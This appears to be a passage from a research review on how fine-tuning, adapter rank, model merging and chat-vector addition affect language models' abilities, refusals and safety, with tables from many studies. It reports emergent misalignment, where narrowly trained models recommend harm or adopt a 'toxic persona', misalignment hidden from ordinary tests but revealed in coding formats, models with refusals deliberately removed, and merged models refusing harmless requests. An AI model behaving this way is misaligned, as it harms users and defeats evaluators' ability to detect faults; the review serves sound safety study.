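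The main test consisted of eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for the Qwen model.

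Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code, and in the other it still wrote insecure code, but the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned, which suggested that the apparent intent behind the code caused the misalignment, rather than the code itself.

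The second control now looks less conclusive. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and again found almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When they added text about class materials and legitimate purposes to the questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the added text. In GPT-4o, the rate with the added text was only 0.3%.

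### Truthfulness, refusals and ability

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found that 7.5% of replies were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. They also ran several standard tests, where higher scores are better.

| Test of GPT-4o | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
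|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Honesty (deception test) | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Safe choices in text games (Machiavelli) | 84.6% | 80.8% | 66.9% |
| Harmful requests refused (StrongREJECT) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The original insecure-code models had done worse on TruthfulQA, at 47.4% according to Dubiński and colleagues. Refusals hardly changed, so a model can refuse to help with a crime and still recommend one unprompted, which is a different failure from the one that Alpaca causes.

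A lower TruthfulQA score could mean the model had lost knowledge. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) checked ability separately in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained rank-32 adapters for eight chat models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested school science, arithmetic (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval). They also measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice.

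They measure misbehaviour as the rise in its rate divided by the largest possible rise. If a model misbehaved in 10% of answers before training and 55% after, the rate rose 45 percentage points out of a possible 90, which gives a score of 50%.

| Model | Rise in misbehaviour | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent replies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 56.5% | −6.7 | −23.0 |
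| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.6% | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 23.6% | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.0% | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.7% | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.7% | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.9% | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.1% | +0.2 | −0.1 |

*Averages over the 13 datasets.*

Of the seven models whose conduct clearly worsened, five stayed within two points of their original scores on the ability tests. Part of the rise in Ministral's misbehaviour may reflect lost ability. None of the three ability tests involves programming, and they mostly fail to detect the fall in coherence, which is a real loss.

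### Bad advice and a single rank-1 adapter

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. These datasets are just as narrow, but the harm is plain in the text. Training on them produced emergent misalignment with full fine-tuning in models of up to 14 billion parameters, with a LoRA adapter in a 32-billion-parameter model, and with a single rank-1 adapter.

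*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the rank-1 result on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using the financial advice. Misaligned answers to the eight questions rose sharply soon after training began, as they did with a rank-32 adapter on all the main matrices.

A rank-1 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 8,192 trained numbers. Even on a matrix a few times larger, it trains roughly one number for every million weights in this model. Rao and colleagues set α to 256, which under the usual α/r scaling multiplies the adapter's output by 256, compared with 2 for their rank-32 adapter. The adapter can therefore change the model's activations by a large amount at that point in the network, though only along one direction.

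One direction may be enough if the model already uses it for something. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into simpler components. Strengthening one direction, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in fine-tuned versions.

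Drake and Eberstadt did a similar test across models. They took the direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers in one fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B and added it to the activations of another version that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but the second model had never been trained on the insecure code.

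Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. Two results count against this as the main cause. Wang and colleagues found just as much misalignment when they used supervised training to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. In Drake and Eberstadt's models, training on secure code moved the chat model's activations back towards the base model about as far as training on insecure code did, but didn't cause the same misbehaviour.

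This helps to reconcile emergent misalignment with the finding that LoRA usually forgets less. A small adapter limits how much a model can learn, but it can still change the model's behaviour substantially, because the change draws on behaviour the model could already produce and needs little new information. The model can therefore still answer Biderman and colleagues' questions about common sense and school science after its behaviour has changed.

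### Whether smaller adapters do less harm

Drake and Eberstadt found that training on insecure code did more harm with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

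*One training run each. Four more runs on insecure code averaged 3.4% for LoRA and 0.3% for full fine-tuning.*

Among the LoRA adapters, the share of misaligned answers fell as rank increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the coding habit by itself, so training strengthens an existing persona that fits the data, whereas a larger adapter can learn the narrow habit directly. On this view, extra capacity doesn't help with bad medical advice because such advice is already closer to the persona.

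The pattern did not hold in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights, where training on insecure code produced at most about 2% misaligned answers at any rank. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse pattern in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The share of misaligned answers, averaged over training on insecure code, bad medical advice and sycophantic replies, rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128.

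Their adapters covered only two attention matrices per layer, and two of their three datasets were not code, so the studies don't contradict each other directly. But they rule out general advice to choose a low or a high rank for safety. A low rank also doesn't reliably protect truthfulness. Mistral 7B lost about 20 points on TruthfulQA even at rank 4, although the average drop was 6 to 9 points and Nghiem and colleagues call the changes small.

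### Incoherence, question choice and differences between models

A damaged model may produce strange answers that a judge wrongly rates as misaligned. The coherence threshold removes the worst of these, but not all. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained models on odd but harmless preferences. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Those rates are as high as many reported for insecure code in open models.

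A rate of a few per cent therefore means little without a matched control. Nghiem and colleagues built one from the sports data by pairing the same 1,000 prompts with either reckless or safety-conscious replies. Models trained on the reckless replies gave misaligned answers in 7% to 26% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 0.5% for those trained on the safety-conscious replies. The content of the replies clearly mattered in this experiment, and the secure-code control supports the same conclusion for GPT-4o.

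The eight questions are also a weak point, because Betley and colleagues picked them after seeing which ones gave interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was 20% on these questions but 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the gap between insecure and secure training was over 30 percentage points on a question about the model's one wish and about 2 points on a question about a user's marriage.

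The same eight questions can also miss harm. In a study by Domingues and colleagues, the questions ranked fine-tuned models much as the full test of 3,202 items did (a correlation of 0.84). But models fine-tuned on insecure code gave 0% misaligned answers to the eight questions on average, while their discriminatory answers rose by 18% of the maximum possible increase.

Models also differ greatly in how easily they become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of their runs. Both have over 200 billion weights, and the effect grew with size. Domingues and colleagues, however, found no clear relation to size. Because of the unusual design of their most resistant model, Qwen3.8-27B, the adapters left part of 48 of its 64 layers untouched, so its resistance may have more to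 do with the adapters' limited coverage than with how it responds to the data.

Some negative results may come from shorter training. Schreiber and Goldstein made 43 large-batch updates, whereas Drake and Eberstadt made 750 small-batch ones. But the type of data matters more. Reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it.

### Attempts at prevention

With insecure code, the misbehaviour often appears after the model has learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals and looked for the last version that did not misbehave significantly more than its secure-code counterpart. In the seven runs that became misaligned, this version kept an average of 93% of the habit of writing insecure code. For GPT-4o, which offers no intermediate versions, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the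 misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance. Stopping early did not work for models trained on medical advice, which became misaligned while still learning the task.

Another approach is to repair the model afterwards. Wang and colleagues removed the measured misalignment with about 200 harmless examples. Rao and colleagues at first needed only 40, and further bad advice then failed to misalign the model again. But their good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again, so some of the apparent repair had come from answer length.

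Ordinary data can also hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation, and under 0.4% of its answers to the plain questions were misaligned. When they asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better, leaving a rate of 0.4% even in the coding format, though both models would have passed a test that used only ordinary questions.

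Earlier training on documents about well-behaved AI did not protect Tice and colleagues' models. Other researchers have tried to block the persona during fine-tuning. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises changes in a small set of internal features that control the misbehaviour. This reduced emergent misalignment, though prolonged training limited the benefit. Drake and Eberstadt instead pushed activations away from the persona direction throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. This cruder method increased misaligned answers from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-weight model and from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion one, while pushing in random directions caused no increase. They suggest that training compensated for the push by strengthening the persona, and that nothing counteracted the stronger persona once the push stopped.

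## Merging specialist models: task scores and refusals

Many people fine-tune the same popular models, and merging can combine their work without further training. But a merged model can inherit bad behaviour as well as skills, and adding together several models' weight changes can damage abilities that all of them had. TIES, DARE and SLERP are three common merging methods that try to reduce this damage.

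### How TIES, DARE and SLERP combine weights

Averaging cancels opposite changes to a weight, and Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, point out a second problem. If only one expert needed to change a weight, the small, unimportant changes of the others dilute its change. TIES addresses both problems in three steps:

1. Trim. In each expert's weight difference, keep the largest changes (by default the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
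2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the changes that remain. The sign of the total decides the direction of the merged change.
3. Merge. Average only the changes that have this sign, leaving out the zeros. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the starting model.

Trimming alone does little harm. Across eleven fine-tuned models, keeping the top 20% of changes gave about the same performance as keeping them all.

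The table follows three weights through the procedure with λ = 1. In this example, trimming removes every change smaller than 0.1.

| Weight | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.40 |
| Second | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Third | +0.30 | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.30 |

For the first weight, TIES drops C's tiny change. The other two add up to +0.10, so TIES keeps only A's change, which is positive. For the second weight, C's change makes the total −0.10, so TIES discards A's change, although it is the largest of the three, and averages the other two. TIES avoids cancellation by keeping only the changes that have the same sign as the total. An expert whose change had the opposite sign gets a weight that has moved in the wrong direction for it, often further than with a plain average.

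DARE, which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario*, sets each weight change to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). Suppose ten weights that feed the same output have each changed by 0.001, and p is 0.9. On average one change remains, and DARE scales it up to 0.01, so the expected total is still 0.01. Real layers add up thousands of such terms, so many of the random errors cancel out.

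Dropping changes is meant to reduce conflicts between experts. With p = 0.9, two experts' changes to the same weight both survive only 1% of the time. The user then adds up the remaining changes or merges them using TIES, a combination called DARE-TIES.

DARE works only when the weight changes are small. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning usually changed a weight by less than 0.002, while continued pretraining could change it by about 0.03. They tested WizardCoder, which was fine-tuned from Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 trained on 500 billion more tokens of code data. When they dropped 10% of the weight differences between WizardCoder and Llama 2, WizardCoder's HumanEval score fell from 63.4% to zero. DARE is therefore a poor choice for specialists built by long continued pretraining, such as Qwen2.5-Coder.

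SLERP uses the models' complete weights instead of their weight differences, and it combines two models at a time. It treats corresponding blocks of weights as two long vectors and moves from one to the other along an arc. *Querit-Reranker* (2026), which uses SLERP to merge search models, gives a formula equivalent to

$$\frac{a\,\sin((1-t)\varphi)+b\,\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin\varphi},$$

where a and b are the two vectors, φ is the angle between them, and t runs from 0 to 1. Some versions, such as the one in *SimMerge* (2026), first scale both vectors to length 1. If two vectors of length 1 are at right angles, their plain average has a length of only 0.71, while the midpoint of the arc still has length 1. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), which describes a popular program for merging, takes SLERP's success as evidence that a curved path between two models often passes through better models than a straight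 one.

For fine-tuned versions of one model, though, the two paths can be almost identical. When two models are 1 degree apart, the midpoint of the arc gives each a weight of 0.50002 instead of 0.5. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model in two ways and found that every layer stayed within about 1 degree of the original. MergeKit treats vectors that close as parallel, and SLERP gave nearly the same scores as plain averaging.

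### Four adapters on one chat model

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, merged four public LoRA adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The mathematics adapter was trained on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The other three, from the FlowerTune series, were for coding, general language tasks and medicine. The table compares several ways of combining the four adapters.

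| Version | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 70.7% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| All four at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| All four at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% | 17.0% |
| All four at 30% strength | 67.5% | 59.8% | 17.4% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% | 17.2% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.4% |
| Half the mathematics adapter subtracted, the rest at full strength | 67.2% | 55.5% | 15.0% |

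*MATH-500 has 500 competition problems. The standard errors are about 1.3, 3.9 and 1.6 points.*

Adding the adapters at full strength lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points and the HumanEval score by 18. Halving every weight difference restored the GSM8K score but only part of the HumanEval score. No version clearly beat the original model on any of the three tests.

Even before merging, the adapters did little to improve task scores. The mathematics adapter raised the MATH-500 score by 1 point, which is within the margin of error, and lowered GSM8K by 4.7 points. The coding adapter lowered HumanEval by 3 points. A merging method could mostly just limit the damage, and a simple way to do that is to make the adapters' changes to the model smaller.

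This may also explain why DARE performed much like plain addition. Here it dropped half of the changes and doubled the rest, so the expected total was the same as at full strength. TIES averages the changes that agree instead of adding them, which weakens the merged change.

Aharon and colleagues do not establish why code suffered most, but the mathematics adapter is the most likely cause. They did not test it on HumanEval by itself. Its weight difference had a total size of 16.6, compared with 1.1 to 1.7 for the others. If the four weight differences were roughly at right angles to each other, the mathematics adapter made up about 98% of the squared size of the combined change. With the other three adapters still at full strength, subtracting half of the mathematics adapter instead of adding all of it raised the HumanEval score from 44.5% to 55.5%.

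Yu and colleagues saw something similar in 2023 with models fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B. The chat model WizardLM scored 36.6% on HumanEval, but only 28.7% after they merged it with the mathematics model WizardMath. A weak code model's score fell from 23.8% to 8.5% when they merged it with WizardMath. Training on mathematics may change weights that programming depends on, and the small coding adapter in the 2026 merge could not make up for that.

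Part of the difference between code and mathematics may also be due to chance. HumanEval is small, so the 18-point loss amounts to 30 problems. A repeat with newer testing software gave a loss of 15 points on HumanEval, compared with 9 on GSM8K.

The half-strength merge may not have lost any programming ability. When Aharon and colleagues allowed ten attempts per problem, it solved 74.4% of HumanEval, against 73.2% for the original model. The full-strength merge solved only 60.4%, so its loss was not limited to first-attempt reliability.

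They also found that a single unsuitable adapter can make merging look much more harmful than it is. One adapter advertised for Llama 3.1 had been trained for Llama 3, and adding it to the other four at full strength lowered the GSM8K score from 61.5% to 38.1%. Another adapter, supposedly for coding, was so small that it had almost no effect.

Such adapters are common. Aharon and colleagues sampled 80 from search results for Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and only six listed the right starting model and had a weight difference large enough to matter. Most of the other 74 were made for another version of the model and may work well on that version. The adapter's configuration file lists the starting model, so this is easy to check before merging.

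### How often a merge beats its best ingredient

An early merge of WizardLM and WizardMath by Yu and colleagues scored 66.3% on GSM8K, slightly above WizardMath's 64.2%, and kept WizardLM's conversational quality. Adding the code model with DARE and TIES improved conversational quality further but lowered the GSM8K score to 58.0%.

Two larger studies used models and adapters that other people had published. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) collected twelve fine-tuned versions of each of four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They merged random groups of these versions and averaged the results over 16 multiple-choice and reasoning tests. The table shows their results for task arithmetic, which combines the weight differences without trimming or choosing signs.

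| Models in the merge | Merges that beat the starting model | Average change from starting model | Merges that beat the reference specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.1 points | 44% |
| 2 | 49% | 0.0 | 52% |
| 4 | 88% | +0.5 | 70% |
| 6 | 100% | +0.7 | 75% |
| 12 | 100% | +1.0 | 75% |

The reference specialist in the last column is meant to be the best of all twelve fine-tuned versions, but it can't be, because 44% of the individual versions beat it. The column probably overstates how well merging worked. With the 8-billion-weight Llama model, no merge of four or more versions beat even this reference. With the other three models, every merge of six or more did, but those merges may not have beaten the true best version.

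The comparison with the starting model is more reliable. Merging many fine-tuned versions gave a small improvement over that model, even though most of the versions were worse than it. Most merges of just two versions gave no improvement.

Combining twelve weight differences helped here, although combining four adapters badly damaged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Hitit and colleagues describe their method as effectively averaging the differences, which would keep the merged model close to the starting one and could explain the contrast. However, their formula adds the differences at full strength.

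TIES gained only 0.1 to 0.2 points on average in their study, but they kept just the largest 10% of changes and multiplied the result by 0.1, so the merged model could hardly have gained or lost much. In a separate test, merging mathematics and medicine specialists together did almost as well in each subject as merging only that subject's specialists. Models with clearly separate skills may therefore be easier to combine than a random collection of models.

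In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Coder and, separately, with Qwen2.5-Math. The merged models mostly scored between their two parents, but they did worse than both on the hardest mathematics test. SLERP gave the best results, while TIES and DARE-TIES gave the worst and often scored below both parents. That fits Yu and colleagues' warning about large weight changes, since both specialists had gone through long continued pretraining. It also agrees with Harmon and colleagues' finding that merging such specialists does not reliably prevent forgetting.

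### Recycling other people's adapters

The second large study tested whether public adapters can help with a new task. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tried several merging methods on 62 tasks, with 100 labelled examples per task. For a fair comparison, they also trained a new adapter on the same 100 examples. The table shows average accuracy with and without this new adapter in the merge.

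| Method | Public adapters only | New adapter included |
|---|---|---|
| TIES, 30 adapters | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| Plain average of 30 adapters | 49.6% | 53.6% |
| 30 adapters with tuned merging weights | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| 30 adapters filled with random numbers, tuned merging weights | not reported | 67.2% |

*The original model scored 46.7% and the new adapter by itself 65.7%.*

Merging public adapters with fixed weights barely improved on the original model. Tuning the weights on the 100 examples helped a lot, but it is close to ordinary training because it sets a separate weight for each adapter in each matrix, up to 30 × 224 = 6,720 adjustable numbers. Training a new adapter on the same examples worked about as well.

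Combining the new adapter with public ones beat the best single adapter by 1.8 points. But replacing the public adapters with random numbers still gave a gain of 1.5 points, so very little of the improvement can have come from what the public adapters had learned. Liu and colleagues suggest that merging acts as regularisation, limiting overfitting to the small training set.

Transfer did help when they merged adapters they had trained themselves on the other test tasks. As they removed the most relevant adapters, the benefit shrank until it matched that of random numbers. Earlier successes may therefore have depended on choosing closely related tasks. Some of the public adapters may also have been unsuitable. Aharon and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues removed files with the wrong shape or invalid numbers, but that these checks can't detect an adapter made for a different but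 similar model.

Neither study measured refusals. Hitit and colleagues' collection included two Llama models labelled "abliterated", meaning someone had deliberately removed their refusals. A merge that included one of them could have gained a point on the 16 tests while becoming much more likely to answer harmful requests.

### Merging a safer model with a less safe one

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a chat model's safety survives merging with a specialist. They merged Mistral's 7-billion-weight chat model with MAmmoTH2, a science and mathematics specialist. Separately, they merged Llama 3 8B Instruct with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical specialist. They gave each model 1,733 harmful requests, and its safety score is the share of its replies that the judge model Llama Guard 2 labelled safe.

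| Pair | Chat model | Specialist | Average of the two | TIES merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral and MAmmoTH2 | 91.5 | 64.8 | 78.2 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM | 97.9 | 48.3 | 73.1 | 89.3 |

The first merge was about 5 points less safe than the average of its parents, and the second was 16 points safer, even though it used the less safe of the two specialists. So the parents' average is a poor predictor of a merged model's safety.

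The way TIES chooses signs can't explain these results. Hammoud and colleagues treated the chat model as the starting point, so by their formula each pair has only one weight difference and no signs can conflict. TIES therefore only trims and scales that difference. DARE-TIES gave almost the same safety scores, 72.9 and 89.3.

How far the merge moves towards the specialist matters here. Hammoud and colleagues tried many settings and reported the one with the highest accuracy in the specialist's subject, without considering safety in the choice. The most accurate setting may have been close to the chat model in one pair and close to the specialist in the other, but they do not report the settings needed to check this.

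The Mistral merge scored 53.7% on science and mathematics questions, above both the chat model (49.6%) and the specialist (53.1%). The Llama merge also beat both its parents on biomedical questions. But 27.3% of the Mistral merge's replies were unsafe, more than three times the chat model's 8.5%, and checking only accuracy would have missed this.

A merged model can be less safe than every model that went into it. Hammoud and colleagues also combined Mistral, MAmmoTH2 and WizardMath, which had safety scores of 91.6, 65.0 and 80.0. When a search program chose the merging weights using only subject questions, the TIES merge had a safety score of 49.1.

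*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that when a chat model was merged with its own base model, the merged model's scores on a toxicity test fell towards the base model's level as the base model's share of the weights grew.

### Choosing merging weights with safety examples

Hammoud and colleagues' remedy was to treat refusing harmful requests as another skill the merged model should keep. Their method needs no human-written data:

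1. An uncensored model writes harmful questions, and every model in the merge answers them. Llama Guard 2 identifies the refusals, and one refusal for each question becomes the target answer. If no model refuses, the question is discarded.
2. Each specialist writes questions in its own subject and answers them.
3. A search program proposes several sets of merging weights and builds a merged model from each. It measures how well each model predicts the target answers to both kinds of question.
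4. The program proposes new weights close to the best ones so far and repeats the process, for 100 rounds in the main experiments.

They used 1,000 questions of each kind and weighted prediction error on the subject answers 0.3 times as heavily as error on the refusals. The next table shows the TIES results: safety scores, measured as before, and accuracy in the specialist's subject.

| How they chose the weights | Mistral pair: safety | Mistral pair: accuracy | Llama pair: safety | Llama pair: accuracy |
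|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying many settings, best accuracy | 72.7 | 53.7% | 89.3 | 74.1% |
| Search with subject questions | 61.6 | 52.0% | 79.8 | 73.2% |
| Search with subject questions and refusals | 78.1 | 54.2% | 96.0 | 73.6% |

The search with refusals made both merges safer than trying many settings did. Accuracy rose by half a point in one pair and fell by half a point in the other. Some settings must therefore have been nearly equal in accuracy but quite different in safety, and a developer who looked only at accuracy had no reason to prefer the safer ones.

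The Llama merge came within 2 points of the original chat model's safety score. The Mistral merge only matched the average of its parents. More than a fifth of its replies were still unsafe, so choosing better weights did not fully restore the chat model's safety.

The quality of the subject questions also affected safety. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the generated biomedical questions with real ones, the Llama merge's safety score rose from 79.8 to 89.7 in the search without refusals, but only from 96.0 to 96.2 in the search with them. Weak generated questions therefore explain part of the large gap between the two kinds of search in the table.

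Llama Guard 2 both selected the refusals and judged the final test, so the merged models may partly have learned to give answers that it rates as safe. Hammoud and colleagues also didn't test whether the merged models refused harmless requests more often. Their multiple-choice accuracy tests might not reveal such refusals, because a model can choose the right option but refuse to answer the same question in conversation.

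The method can only preserve refusals that at least one source model already gives. If all the available specialists are unsafe, the developer has to bring in an aligned model, for example by adding its weight difference.

### When the larger change wins

Choudhary and colleagues show that a merge can also preserve refusals at the expense of another skill. They fully fine-tuned one version of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, to rate medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and another to refuse harmful requests, including ones disguised to get around safety training. Each merge gave the two versions equal weight.

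| Version | Harm level correct | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept almost all of the refusals but lost nearly all of the ability to rate harm. Their refusal rates were far above the average of 44.4% for their parent models, though they also refused more harmless requests than the original model did.

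The two weight differences were almost exactly at right angles, so cancellation can't have been the main problem. But the refusal training used about 29 times as many examples, and its change was four to five times as large in every layer. This size difference matters especially for TIES, which trims small changes and chooses signs by total size. When the two versions changed a weight in opposite directions, the refusing version's direction prevailed 73.5% of the time.

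To test this explanation, Choudhary and colleagues repeated the refusal training with only 9,000 examples, the same number as for the other version. The plain average then refused 58.8% of the disguised requests but rated only 10.5% of the medical requests correctly. With DARE-TIES, refusals fell to 29.2% and correct ratings rose to 20.0%. The relative size of the changes affects what the merged model retains, but using training sets of equal size did not produce a model with both skills.

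The merged model scored 0.6% when rating harm on four levels. Guessing would give about 25%, so the score suggests that the model usually failed to give a rating in the required form. It may have refused instead, even if it could still tell the levels apart internally, as Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The test therefore can't establish Choudhary and colleagues' conclusion that merging destroyed the model's ability to recognise levels of harm.

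An equal-weight merge also halves each version's weight changes, and the rating skill might have failed at half strength even without the refusal training. Testing the rating version alone at half strength would show whether it does. Choudhary and colleagues propose a related experiment, rescaling the two weight differences to the same size before merging them.

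## Adding instruction-tuning weights to a domain model

A base model trained further on medical or financial text rarely refuses harmful requests and doesn't follow instructions well. Teaching it to do both takes conversation data and human ratings, which the developers of open models rarely release. But many of them release both the base model and its instruction-tuned version. A user can subtract the base model's weights from the instruction-tuned model's weights and add the difference to the domain model.

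### The operation and its conditions

The formula is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{domain}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

This is the same as merging a domain expert and a chat expert with λ = 1 for both.

*Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the method to build chat models in new languages. The team trained the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and then added the difference. GPT-4 rated the new model's answers to 80 questions at 7.03 out of 10. The chat model scored 6.46 after training on the same text and then on about 80,000 Chinese instruction examples. Toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.07 with the added difference and 0.11 in the chat model trained on the Chinese text alone. Adding the difference afterwards therefore avoided some of the damage that Li and Lee had found.

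As in other merges, the models must share an architecture and a starting point, and both the base model and its chat version must be available.

*Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) describes training a LoRA adapter on the base model and then attaching it to the chat model. This gives the same result as adding the difference between the chat and base weights to the adapted base model.

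The two changes can still partly cancel, as in other merges. Hirano and Imajo (2024) checked for this in a Japanese finance model in *The Construction of Instruction-tuned LLMs for Finance without Instruction Data*. The cosine similarity between the domain change and the instruction change averaged 0.002 across the model's weight matrices and never exceeded 0.21, so there was little cancellation. They concluded that the two changes were independent.

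That conclusion goes too far, because two random changes to a large matrix would also be almost at right angles. Interference can also arise between layers. If a layer receives the input x, its new output is

$$W_{\text{base}}\,x + D\,x + I\,x,$$

where D is the domain change and I the instruction change. The last term is what the chat model would have computed only if x is the same, but x comes from earlier layers that the domain training has altered. The further that training moved the model, the less the instruction change fits it. *GIFT* (2026) tries to improve the fit in advance by using the chat model's confidence in each token to weight the training of the base model.

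Some researchers also adjust how much of the difference they add. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, trained base models on fiction and found that they had to balance instruction following against the variety the models had gained. *EstLLM* (2026) likewise uses a scaling factor for an Estonian model. Adding only half of the difference lowered the rating of one of Huang and colleagues' Chinese models from 7.07 to 4.61, but it barely changed the rating of a version that had already had Chinese instruction training.

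### News text and instruction following

Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, compared the two starting points. They trained the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B on up to one billion tokens of recent news articles, then added the instruction difference to the trained base model. The table shows the results for one billion tokens, as percentages.

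| Test | Base | Base + news | Chat | Chat + news | Base + news + difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, whole prompts | 9.1 | 9.8 | 35.3 | 22.6 | 37.5 |
| IFEval, single instructions | 17.9 | 17.9 | 47.8 | 35.3 | 51.7 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 34.5 | 35.5 | 39.7 | 35.5 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K | 49.6 | 47.1 | 75.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K, required format only | 49.2 | 39.0 | 75.0 | 55.4 | 49.5 |
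| TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 47.4 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 56.2 |

*Both IFEval rows use the strict score.*

The chat model lost more than a third of its IFEval score on whole prompts. The score fell to 29.2% after training on 100 million tokens of news text and to 26.8% after 500 million. The base model had little instruction-following ability to lose. Its knowledge scores held up, but it became worse at giving arithmetic answers in the required format.

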